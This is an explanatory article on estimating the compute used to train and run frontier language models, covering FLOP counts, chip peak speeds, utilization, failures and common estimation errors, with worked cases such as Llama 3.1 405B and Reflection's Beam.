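# Estimating the compute needed to train and to run frontier language models

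## The quantities being estimated

Large language models are programs that read and write text by doing arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model. Thousands of specialised chips run it over an enormous body of text for weeks or months, shifting the numbers slightly after each batch of text to improve the model's predictions. Developers of the leading ("frontier") models seldom publish how much computing this took. Outsiders want to know partly because models trained with more computing tend to perform better. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, gives this pattern as the reason for estimating training compute.

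"Compute" can refer to several quantities, including the number of operations training took, the number of chips it occupied and for how long, and the memory the model needs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the run reaches 40% of that, which is typical, it takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 4,000 chips for 44 days. The finished parameters, at two bytes each, fill 200 gigabytes, and three H100s have enough memory to hold them.

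If the developer doubles the training text, the number of operations and the chip-hours also double, but the finished model still takes up 200 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the memory without changing the number of operations.

### Operations, parameters and tokens

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Totals are measured in FLOP and speeds in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Chip makers write the speed as "FLOPS", which readers easily mistake for a total. The prefixes are tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸). Some papers use the petaFLOP/s-day, which is the work done in one day by a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

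Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Epoch AI counts a multiply-add as two FLOP, as chip makers do in their specifications. Some measuring software counts it as one, so its totals may need doubling.

A model's parameters, also called weights, are stored in large tables (matrices) arranged in layers. In the forward pass, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by one matrix after another, and predicts the next token. Each parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For example, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million parameters and takes about 8.4 million FLOP per token.

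A trained model writes text using only forward passes. Training adds the backward pass, which starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how the error depends on the layer's input. The second result is then used in the calculations for the preceding layer. Each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token to the forward pass's 2, which gives the six in the rule of thumb. The rule is approximate because the table in which a model looks up each token's starting numbers holds parameters but does no arithmetic, while attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the tokens before it, adds operations that grow with the length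 of the text.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has, in many of its layers, a set of parallel sub-networks called experts and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Leading language models have moved from the dense design to this one, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* notes, so their size now has to be given as both total parameters and active parameters per token. A model with 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active per token needs as much memory as a trillion-parameter dense model (2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter), but only about as much arithmetic as a 50-billion-parameter one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, counts only the active experts when estimating training compute. Using the total instead would make the estimate for this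 model twenty times too high.

Training also has stages. Pretraining, usually the longest, teaches the model to predict ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers (rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Full training compute is the total FLOP spent to produce the final weights, including all these stages but not abandoned runs or side experiments. Published figures can cover less. Epoch AI records pretraining compute in its main column, including that of any base model the developer started from, and records fine-tuning compute separately.

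### What limits a chip

An accelerator is a processor built for AI arithmetic. Examples include NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Three limits describe an accelerator well enough for most estimates.

A chip's peak arithmetic speed is the highest FLOP/s that its maker states for a given number format. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of that peak, according to Epoch AI, and this percentage is called their utilization. Memory capacity is the gigabytes of fast memory packaged with the processor, which determines how much of a model one chip can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between that memory and its arithmetic circuits.

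Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a chip depends on the job. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes from memory in that time, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte read to stay busy. A two-byte parameter is used in two operations per token, or one per byte, so the chip must process roughly 300 tokens at once to reach that ratio. Training easily exceeds this number because it processes tokens in very large batches. A model writing a reply to a single user produces one token at a time, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

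Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* draws the same distinction between memory capacity and bandwidth for hardware buyers. Capacity helps a chip hold the model, store the attention data for long conversations (the KV cache) and serve many users at once, while bandwidth helps it generate text faster. Buyers who compare only peak arithmetic speed will overlook bandwidth, which determines the speed each user sees.

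### Number formats

Chips can store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP32 takes 32 bits, or four bytes, per number. BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format that Google introduced, takes two bytes, FP8 takes one byte, and FP4 takes half a byte. Shorter formats are less precise, so developers choose the shortest one that does not noticeably harm the model.

Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces the memory they need proportionally. It also speeds up computation, because a multiplier for shorter numbers takes up less of the chip, so designers can fit in more multipliers or split a wide one in two. Each byte that arrives from memory also carries more numbers. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in slides on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, list the rate per processing block as 4,096 multiply-adds per clock cycle in BF16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4. Google has published less about its newest TPU, but the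 chip analysts at xpu.pub infer that each of its 16-bit data paths handles two 8-bit multiply-adds.

Designers usually double a chip's peak speed when the number format is half as long, but some chips depart from this pattern. NVIDIA's A100 has no FP8 mode. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the same peak in FP8 as in BF16 for two earlier TPUs, so on those chips FP8 saves memory but does not raise peak speed. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, has an FP8 peak more than four times its BF16 peak. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that FP8 speed rose about 3.5 times from the previous generation and 16-bit speed only about 1.6 times, and it sees this as a continued emphasis on short formats.

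The shortest formats need scaling factors to stay accurate. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of FP4, every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes an average of 4.5 bits. This is why NVIDIA says FP8 takes about 1.8 times as much memory as NVFP4, rather than twice as much.

Epoch AI does not adjust FLOP totals for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. Two models with equal training compute may therefore have used very different amounts of hardware.

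### Peak figures for current chips

The table gives the peak speed of each chip in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication, while in "sparse" mode it skips some of those that involve zeros. This sense of "dense" is unrelated to dense models.

| Chip | BF16, dense (TFLOP/s) | FP8, dense (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
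|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB, SXM) | 312 | none | 80 GB | 2.0 |
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM) | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| NVIDIA GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 186 GB | 8.0 |
| NVIDIA GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 GiB (206 GB) | 7.4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 GB | 19.2 |

Several of these numbers differ from those shown first on the manufacturer's page, usually because of sparsity. For the A100, NVIDIA lists both the dense speed (without sparsity), 312 TFLOP/s, and the sparse speed, 624. Its H100 product page shows 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16, and the fact that the dense speed is half that appears only in a datasheet footnote. NVIDIA (2026) likewise lists 5,000 for a GB200 chip, with a note that the dense speed is half that. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives dense figures in BF16 and FP8 but a sparse one for the FP4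 speed at the top of its list. According to Epoch AI, sparsity matters only for running finished models, so using the larger number in a training estimate mistakenly doubles the result.

Mistaking the unit of hardware causes larger errors. NVIDIA sells its GB300 chips in racks of 72, and its product page gives the speed of the whole rack, 360 petaFLOP/s in BF16. Dividing by 72, then halving to remove the speedup from sparsity, gives the 2,500 TFLOP/s in the table. This agrees with SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, which gives the same BF16 and FP8 speeds for the GB300 as for the GB200. Strictly, "GB200" is the name of a module with two GPUs and one CPU, which NVIDIA lists separately at twice the speed of a single GPU. Google's software shows each TPU7x as two devices because the chip consists of two linked halves, so a log that shows 2,000 devices refers to 1,000 chips.

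Variants of the same chip also differ in speed. The PCIe card version of the H100 is about a quarter slower than the SXM version in the table, and a Blackwell GPU in an eight-chip server peaks at 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16, a tenth below the rack-mounted version. Smaller discrepancies hardly matter. For example, Tom's Hardware reported Rubin's memory bandwidth at launch as 22 TB/s, while NVIDIA's page now lists 19.2 TB/s, and SemiAnalysis counts 278 GB of the GB300's 288 GB as usable.

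Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do per byte read to keep its circuits busy. In BF16, this number rose from about 150 for an A100 to 295 for an H100 and 310 for a GB200, then fell to 210 for Rubin. In FP8 it has kept rising, from about 590 on the H100 to 910 on Rubin, so the peak speeds of short formats have become harder for software to reach.

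### Racks, clusters and the links between chips

Frontier models often no longer fit in one accelerator's memory, and a run that would take months on a few machines can finish in days or weeks on many. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* gives both as reasons for spreading training over thousands of chips. The chips then have to exchange data constantly. They send each other intermediate results when they share one copy of the model, and parameter changes after every batch.

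Links between chips are faster inside a rack than between racks. Inside a GB200 or GB300 rack, NVIDIA's NVLink system connects all 72 chips at 1.8 terabytes per second per chip, counting both directions, or 900 gigabytes per second each way. A cluster connects many of these racks through one network. Each GB300 chip connects to that network at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, a ninth of its one-way speed inside the rack.

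Google builds larger units with a different layout. Its pods contain up to 9,216 TPU7x chips, arranged in a three-dimensional grid. Each chip connects directly to its nearest neighbours, with a total bandwidth of 1,200 gigabytes per second counting both directions. Data for a distant chip passes through other chips. Between pods, Google Cloud lists 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second per chip, which is tens of times slower.

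Slow links between chips leave computing capacity unused. Sending one gigabyte takes about 1 millisecond at NVLink speed and 10 milliseconds over the GB300's outside network. In those 10 milliseconds, the chip could do 25 trillion BF16 operations at its peak rate. Engineers hide part of the delay by computing and sending at the same time, and they try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. Mixture-of-experts models produce a lot of traffic because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* attributes the rack's strength in serving such models to its direct connections, which allow experts to be spread across dozens of chips without any token crossing the slower network.

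MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Its results show that with good links, training speed can rise almost in proportion to the number of chips. On the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3, going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin chips cut the time from 16.12 to 4.14 minutes, so four times the chips gave 3.9 times the speed. The gains are smaller in larger systems. Hardwareluxx lists 1.53 minutes for 8,192 GB300 chips and 1.38 for 10,240, so 25% more chips gave 11% more speed. Google's TPU7x took 1.70 minutes with 8,192 chips, which makes the GB300 about 11% faster. The peak speeds in the table would suggest 8%, but software and networks also affect the result. In a new reinforcement-learning test on the model Qwen3.5, extra chips helped much less on both Rubin and GB300. Hardwareluxx suspects that the limit is dividing up the work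 or communication, more than the chips.

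## Estimating training compute from chip counts and run time

Some developers publish how many chips a training run used and for how long, even when they keep the model's size secret. In other cases outsiders piece these numbers together from company announcements and press reports. One multiplication turns them into an estimate:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization

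Developers often report chips and time as a single quantity, chip-hours. Outsiders can look up the peak speed if they know the chip and the number format, but they usually have to guess the utilization.

Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, as an example. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one NVIDIA V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that the run used 16-bit numbers, for which a V100's peak speed is 125 TFLOP/s, and that the chips reached 30% of that speed. The estimate is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds/day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

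### Testing the formula on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters that it released in July 2024, to test the formula. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes in the family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest. Meta's paper on the family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that each chip sustained 380 to 430 TFLOP/s, depending on the configuration, and gives this as 38–43% of the BF16 peak. Those percentages fit a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so Meta divided by the dense speed. With 40% as a middle value, the calculation runs:

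- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 = 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every chip had run at its peak
- × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta puts its training budget at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the estimate from parameters and tokens. The chip-time estimate is therefore about 16% too high. Much of the gap probably comes from downtime, because chips waiting for a job to restart still add to the chip-hours, while the 38–43% utilization applies only to chips that are training. Meta reports that useful training took more than 90% of the elapsed time, and multiplying by 0.9 lowers the estimate to 4.0 × 10²⁵. The remaining few percent could come from later training stages, since the model card does not break down the hours. Over all the listed hours, the chips averaged about 35% of their peak.

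The two smaller models in the family averaged much lower utilization. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) puts the training compute of the 8B model at 7.49 × 10²³ FLOP and that of the 70B model at 6.55 × 10²⁴. Given Meta's chip-hours for each (1.46 million and 7.0 million), average utilization was 14% for the 8B model and 26% for the 70B. Assuming 40% for the 8B model would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.8. Utilization may appear low partly because Meta spent some of the hours on something other than pretraining, which would affect the figure for a small model more.

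Wani and colleagues use the formula in reverse, to calculate chip-hours from FLOP. Assuming Llama 3's 38% utilization, they estimate that training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B would take 1.26 million H100-hours. At the 14% utilization that Meta's 8B model averaged, it would take about 3.4 million.

### Model utilization and hardware utilization

Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced the standard measure, model FLOP utilization (MFU), in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. MFU is the number of operations per second that the model's calculations require, divided by the combined peak speed of all the chips. Developers calculate the required operations from the number of tokens the run processes per second. For example, Meta's first LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 148 TFLOP/s,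 or 47.5% of the A100's peak of 312. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.5% for the same run because it also counts attention operations.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips carry out, including repeated ones. Most repeated operations come from recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. For a large model or a long text, activations can overflow the chips' memory, so developers can discard most of them and run the forward pass again when the backward pass needs them. Each token then takes 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 operations per parameter instead of 6. The chips carry out a third more operations to process the same text, so a run with an HFU of 48% has an MFU of only 36%.

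Older sources do not always specify whether they report MFU or HFU. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM team estimated training time as 8 × tokens × parameters, divided by the number of chips and the speed each achieved. The factor of 8 includes the repeated forward pass. Epoch AI lists utilization rates of 43–52% for this work, which correspond to an MFU of about 32–39%. Estimating training compute from chip counts and run time requires MFU, and using HFU instead overstates the result by up to a third. The two are nearly equal for Llama 3's main training stage because Meta had enough memory to keep the activations.

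Developers also use different peaks when they calculate utilization. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, always divides by a chip's BF16 peak. If the chip's FP8 peak is twice as high, this makes the utilization of an FP8 run double what it would be using the FP8 peak. Neither choice causes an error if the estimator multiplies by the same peak the developer divided by.

Developers calculate model FLOP utilization (MFU) from token and parameter counts, so an estimate that uses a published MFU mostly recovers the developer's own operation count and is not independent evidence about compute. The method is more useful when a developer has disclosed only hardware, but then the utilization has to come from other runs.

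### What keeps chips below their peak

Large training runs lose speed mainly because of how developers divide the work. For Llama 3 405B, Meta split each matrix across the 8 chips in a server and split the model's layers across 16 such servers. It ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different text, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Meta sent the heaviest traffic between chips over the fastest links and overlapped much of the rest with computation, but chips sat idle during the communication it could not overlap.

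Chips can lose time even when communication is meant to overlap with computation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes such a case. Reflection pretrained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters, on 6,144 GB300 chips. One small routine, which rescales numbers between layers, took up so many of each chip's processing units that the communication software had to wait. Replacing the routine with a faster version cut the time per training step by 10%.

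Splitting the layers into a pipeline also adds idle time. When a batch starts, the chips that hold the last layers are idle until the first results reach them, and when it ends, the chips that hold the first layers are idle while the others finish. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into small pieces and giving each group of chips several slices of the model. Meta gives the ratio of idle time to working time as (PP − 1)/(V × M), where PP is the number of groups in the pipeline, V the number of slices each group holds and M the number of pieces. With 16 groups, four slices and 32 pieces, the ratio is 15/128, or 12%. With 16 pieces, it is 23%. Meta had this problem when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384. It kept the total batch the same, so each copy of the model got half as much text per step, and the speed per chip fell from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s.

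Some steps involve so little arithmetic that memory bandwidth limits their speed. Rescaling a list of numbers, for instance, takes only a few operations per number read. Reflection merged several such steps into single routines so the chips would not have to write intermediate values to memory and read them back. Starting each routine also takes a fixed time, which matters most for small models. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, shows the effect on four H100s. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reached an MFU of 12.4%. MFU rose to 48% at 560 million parameters and about 51% at 1.5 and 3.2 billion, then fell to 42% at 6 billion.

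Mixture-of-experts models lose more time to communication than dense ones because tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every expert layer, in both the forward and backward passes. The experts also do less arithmetic per token than a dense layer of the same total size, which leaves less computation to overlap with the communication. NVIDIA explains that small delays add up over the layers until they can no longer be overlapped with computation, and adding chips then stops increasing speed. Uneven routing makes this worse because chips have to wait when the router sends many tokens to an expert on another chip.

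A single slow machine can delay thousands of others, because every chip must finish a step before any can start the next. Meta found such machines hard to detect, since they kept working and the delays looked like slow communication. Reflection guarded against them by grading its servers and using only the best 16 of the 18 in each rack. Throughput on Llama 3 also varied by 1–2% over the day, because higher temperatures around noon caused the chips to lower their clock speed.

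### Failures and restarts

MFU covers only the time when training is running. Estimates that start from calendar time also have to account for failures, which are frequent in large runs. The chips work in step, so losing one usually stops the whole job. Engineers then have to find the fault, replace the machine, load the last saved copy of the training state (a checkpoint) and repeat the training done since then.

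Meta's log for Llama 3 405B is the best-known record of this. The run had 466 interruptions in a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, defects in the GPUs' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. The table in Meta's paper gives the share caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%, and with that correction the table's percentages add up to 100. Other publications have repeated the wrong figure, including *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults.

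Such failures are rare per chip. Meta's 16,384 chips ran for about 21 million chip-hours in those 54 days, with one unexpected interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, or nearly six years for one chip. A run on 100,000 chips with the same failure rate would stop every half hour. Rates differ a lot between clusters, though. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another report by Meta in which jobs with 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours on average, or once per 8,100 chip-hours. That is about six times the rate of the Llama 3 run.

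Reflection's report on Beam gives more detail on the time lost to each failure. Pretraining lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for other purposes, and the job recovered from failures 103 times. It typically took 9.7 minutes to get from a failure to the first new training step. The chips then needed another 34 minutes to reach 90% of their normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%, so a typical restart took about an hour in all. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it was back at full speed.

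Reflection defines "goodput" as the share of elapsed time spent on steps kept in the final model. It was 77% for the whole of Beam's pretraining. In the last fifth of the steps, after the engineers had changed the alarm settings, checkpoint timing and the detection of faulty hardware, it reached 92%. ByteDance's ByteRobust system achieved 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. For Meta's OPT-175B, an early large model trained on 992 A100s, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) puts the time lost to failures at 56%.

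With goodput as an extra factor, the formula can start from calendar time. Reflection gives Beam's average MFU, including the slow periods after restarts, as 18% of a dense BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. Its pretraining compute is then:

6,144 chips × 21.9 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting operations from Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the methods agree to within 10%. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates, and who assumed 40% utilization as for Llama 3, would have estimated 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times too high, and it is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act imposes additional duties on developers.

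### Utilization measured since Llama 3

Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% fits most dense models whose developers have published figures. Two mixture-of-experts models from 2026 fall below it.

| Training run | Chips | Model FLOP utilization |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, dense | 2,048 A100 | 49% |
| ByteDance's MegaScale, 175B dense | 12,288 of the A100's generation | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, dense | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
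| EngGPT2, mixture of experts | up to 512 A100 | 21% |
| Beam, mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, mixture of experts | 256 GB300 | 33% of FP8 peak |

EngGPT2 is an Italian model from Engineering Group, with 16 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report utilization for each stage of its training. It averaged 21% in pretraining, with peaks of 31%, and was 14% in training on long texts, 8% in the reasoning-focused "mid-training" stage that followed, and below 10% in the final fine-tuning. They apply the chip-time formula to each stage. Pretraining took 235,000 A100-hours, which at 21% of 312 TFLOP/s comes to 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the other stages bring the total to 5.7 × 10²². The stages with low utilization hardly change the total here because they took only about 7% of the chip-hours. A single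 rate for all of training would be a poor guide for a model whose developer spends much of its computing on reinforcement learning, where utilization also tends to be low.

Beam's rates also fell after pretraining, to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000 tokens. Part of that drop occurs because Reflection's count leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which was only about 2% of the total in pretraining but grows with the length of the text. The percentages therefore understate how much useful work the chips did on long texts.

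Beam's pretraining utilization is low partly because its chips are so fast. At 18% of peak, each GB300 averaged about 405 TFLOP/s. Meta got almost the same from each H100 when training Llama 3, although the GB300's BF16 peak is more than twice as high. Networks and memory have not sped up as much as arithmetic, so newer chips are idle more of the time unless developers redesign the software for them.

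NVIDIA reports higher speeds for the same chip in its own tests, with a record of 1,648 TFLOP/s per GB300 when pretraining DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion total and about 37 billion active parameters. The announcement does not state the number format, but NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists an almost identical test (same model, same number of chips, 1,635 TFLOP/s) in MXFP8, a version of FP8. The right divisor is therefore the dense FP8 peak of 5,000 TFLOP/s, which gives a utilization of 33%. Dividing by the BF16 peak of 2,500 would give 66%, and dividing by the sparse FP8 peak of 10,000 would give 16%.

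NVIDIA presents the record as a nearly threefold gain over the previous generation, the GB200, which had earlier reached 606 TFLOP/s. Most of that gain came from software. With the newer software, the GB200 reaches 1,276 TFLOP/s in NVIDIA's table, so the GB300 is only 28% faster under similar conditions. The choice of training software also matters. On the same GB300 system, NVIDIA's Megatron Core reached 1,648 TFLOP/s, while JAX, an open framework from Google, reached 1,025 after improving almost tenfold in six months. A developer's utilization can therefore change within months on the same chips.

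Real training can be expected to run at lower rates than these tests for several reasons. NVIDIA forces tokens to spread evenly among the experts, according to a note in another edition of its *Performance Summary*, whereas a real router sends more to some than to others. The tests use only 256 chips. Their FLOP counts also appear to include attention, since the listed speeds imply about 260 billion FLOP per token, 17% more than six times the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is also one of the models with higher rates. On GB300s in the same format, NVIDIA lists 1,306 TFLOP/s (26% of the FP8 peak) for Qwen3 235B, 1,077 (22%) for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 748 (15%) for DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

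An outsider estimating the compute for a current mixture-of-experts run on GB300s has a wide range of possible throughputs per chip to choose from. Beam's average of about 405 TFLOP/s is a plausible lower end, since Reflection trained in BF16 and Beam was its first open-weight model. NVIDIA's 1,648 TFLOP/s is close to the best anyone has reported. The leading developers do not publish their rates, but they have had more practice than Reflection and strong financial reasons to use FP8 where they can. A guess of 800 TFLOP/s is within about a factor of two of either end.

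### How utilization changes as runs grow

Developers want to finish training within a few months, so they train larger models on more chips, which lowers utilization beyond some point. Longer runs on the same chips do not have to lose efficiency. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) presents an Epoch AI tool that calculates where utilization starts to fall. The user enters the chip's speed, its memory and the delay in starting each calculation, along with the network's delay and bandwidth at each level (for example, 900 gigabytes per second between H100s in one server and 100 between servers). The user also supplies assumptions about how the model's shape, the training data and the batch size scale with the size of the run. For each amount of training compute, the tool searches for the best way to split the work among the chips and plots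 the highest possible utilization.

Utilization falls in large runs because each chip gets a smaller piece of the work. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more text to each batch does little to improve training, so developers can't keep increasing the batch in proportion to the number of chips. They have to split the matrices into smaller pieces instead. Halving each side of two square matrices reduces the arithmetic of multiplying them to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chips spend a larger share of their time on communication. The delays in sending messages and starting calculations do not shrink.

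To demonstrate the tool, Erdil and Besiroglu asked how large a training run would have been possible in 2012 with the GTX 580, the graphics card used to train the image-recognition program AlexNet. They required the run to finish in three months and to keep at least 80% of the card's highest sustainable utilization. The largest such run was 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. It would have taken about 16 million cards and cost around $5 billion. The best arrangement split each matrix 512 ways and the layers 32 ways, with 1,024 copies of the model.

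The simulator assumes ideal conditions, and some of its inputs for the GTX 580, such as network delays, are guesses. It also leaves out failures. Even if those 16 million cards had failed as rarely as Meta's H100s, the run would have stopped about every 11 seconds. The simulator's curves are therefore upper limits, useful mainly for checking whether an assumed utilization is possible.

Measurements on real clusters so far show moderate losses in speed per chip as the number of chips grows. NVIDIA lost 1.5% when it went from 256 to 1,024 GB300s on DeepSeek-V3, and Meta lost 7% when it doubled the number of H100s to 16,384.

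The MLPerf Training v6.1 results for DeepSeek-V3 include larger systems, and speed per chip fell 11% between 8,192 and 10,240 GB300s. MLPerf measures training time and does not count operations, so the results cannot give an MFU, and part of the drop may come from larger batches, which teach the model less per token. Software again made a large difference. Hardwareluxx reports gains of about 20% on AMD's chips with unchanged hardware and 20–85% for NVIDIA, depending on the task.

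### Common mistakes and their size

Most mistakes with this method make the estimate too high because they ignore something that reduces the useful work. The table shows how far off each mistake would make the estimate in a known case.

| Mistake | Known case | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse peak speed in place of the dense one | H100: 1,979 in place of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 | 2 times too high |
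| FP8 peak for a run in BF16 | H100 or GB300 | 2 times too high |
| The same mistake on the newest chip | Rubin: 17,500 in place of 4,000 TFLOP/s | 4.4 times too high |
| Chips owned in place of chips used | Llama 3: 24,576 in place of 16,384 | 1.5 times too high |
| Largest number of chips for the whole run | EngGPT2: 512 GPUs for 23 days | 1.2 times too high |
| Calendar time in place of useful running time | Beam | 1.3 times too high |
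| The same mistake for a run with many failures | OPT-175B | 2.3 times too high |
| HFU in place of MFU | Any run that repeats the whole forward pass | 1.3 times too high |
| Utilization borrowed from a dense model | Llama 3's 40% for Beam | 2.2 times too high |

Sparse speeds are easy to overlook because they often appear next to dense ones. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the BF16 speed of NVIDIA's B200 as 2.25 petaFLOP/s and that of the newer B300 as 5 petaFLOP/s. The B200 figure is dense, but the B300 figure appears to be sparse. The table therefore makes the B300 look more than twice as fast, although their dense BF16 speeds are about the same.

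The number format has become harder to guess. Epoch AI's older advice was to assume FP32 for models from before 2019 and the faster 16-bit formats for large models from companies. On current chips the choice is often between BF16 and FP8, and knowing the chip is not enough to tell which was used. Reflection trained Beam mainly in BF16 on the same kind of chip that NVIDIA used to set its record in FP8. Faster formats also raise the speed by less than their peaks suggest. When NVIDIA switched its Nemotron 3 Super model from MXFP8 to the 4-bit format NVFP4 on GB300s, throughput rose by only 4%, from 831 to 864 TFLOP/s. The FP4 peak is three times as high, so an outsider who assumed the same utilization in both formats would have expected throughput to triple.

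Chip counts in announcements usually describe a whole cluster. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had 24,576 GPUs, of which the run used at most 16,384. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others as spares or for less important jobs, so a count based on all the GPUs in Beam's 96 racks would be an eighth too high. EngGPT2's pretraining run used up to 512 GPUs over about 23 days. Using all 512 throughout would have taken 283,000 chip-hours, but the actual total was 235,000.

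People also confuse figures that appear close together in the same source. The hardware news site Notebookcheck wrote that Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million GPU-hours, which is Meta's total for all three models in the family. The 405B model took 30.84 million, so the total is 27% too high. Using the 54 days in Meta's failure log gives an underestimate, because they cover only part of the run. Multiplying 54 days by 16,384 chips gives 21 million chip-hours, which is 31% too low. Dividing chip-hours by the number of chips exposes errors like these. At 30.84 million hours on 16,384 chips, the run would take 78 days, so 54 days cannot be its full length.

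These errors multiply when combined. For Beam, using the sparse peak, assuming 40% utilization and counting calendar time would together make the estimate almost six times too high. Epoch AI's margins of error allow for some of this. If only utilization is unknown, Epoch AI rates an estimate as "confident", meaning it expects the true value to be within a factor of three in 90% of cases. If the number format is also unknown, which can change the result fourfold, the rating may drop to "likely", which widens the margin to a factor of ten. Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly when it has enough information, because that method doesn't require a guess about utilization.

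## Estimating training compute from model size and data

Developers of open models usually publish the number of parameters and the amount of training text. With these two numbers, an outsider can estimate training compute without knowing anything about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

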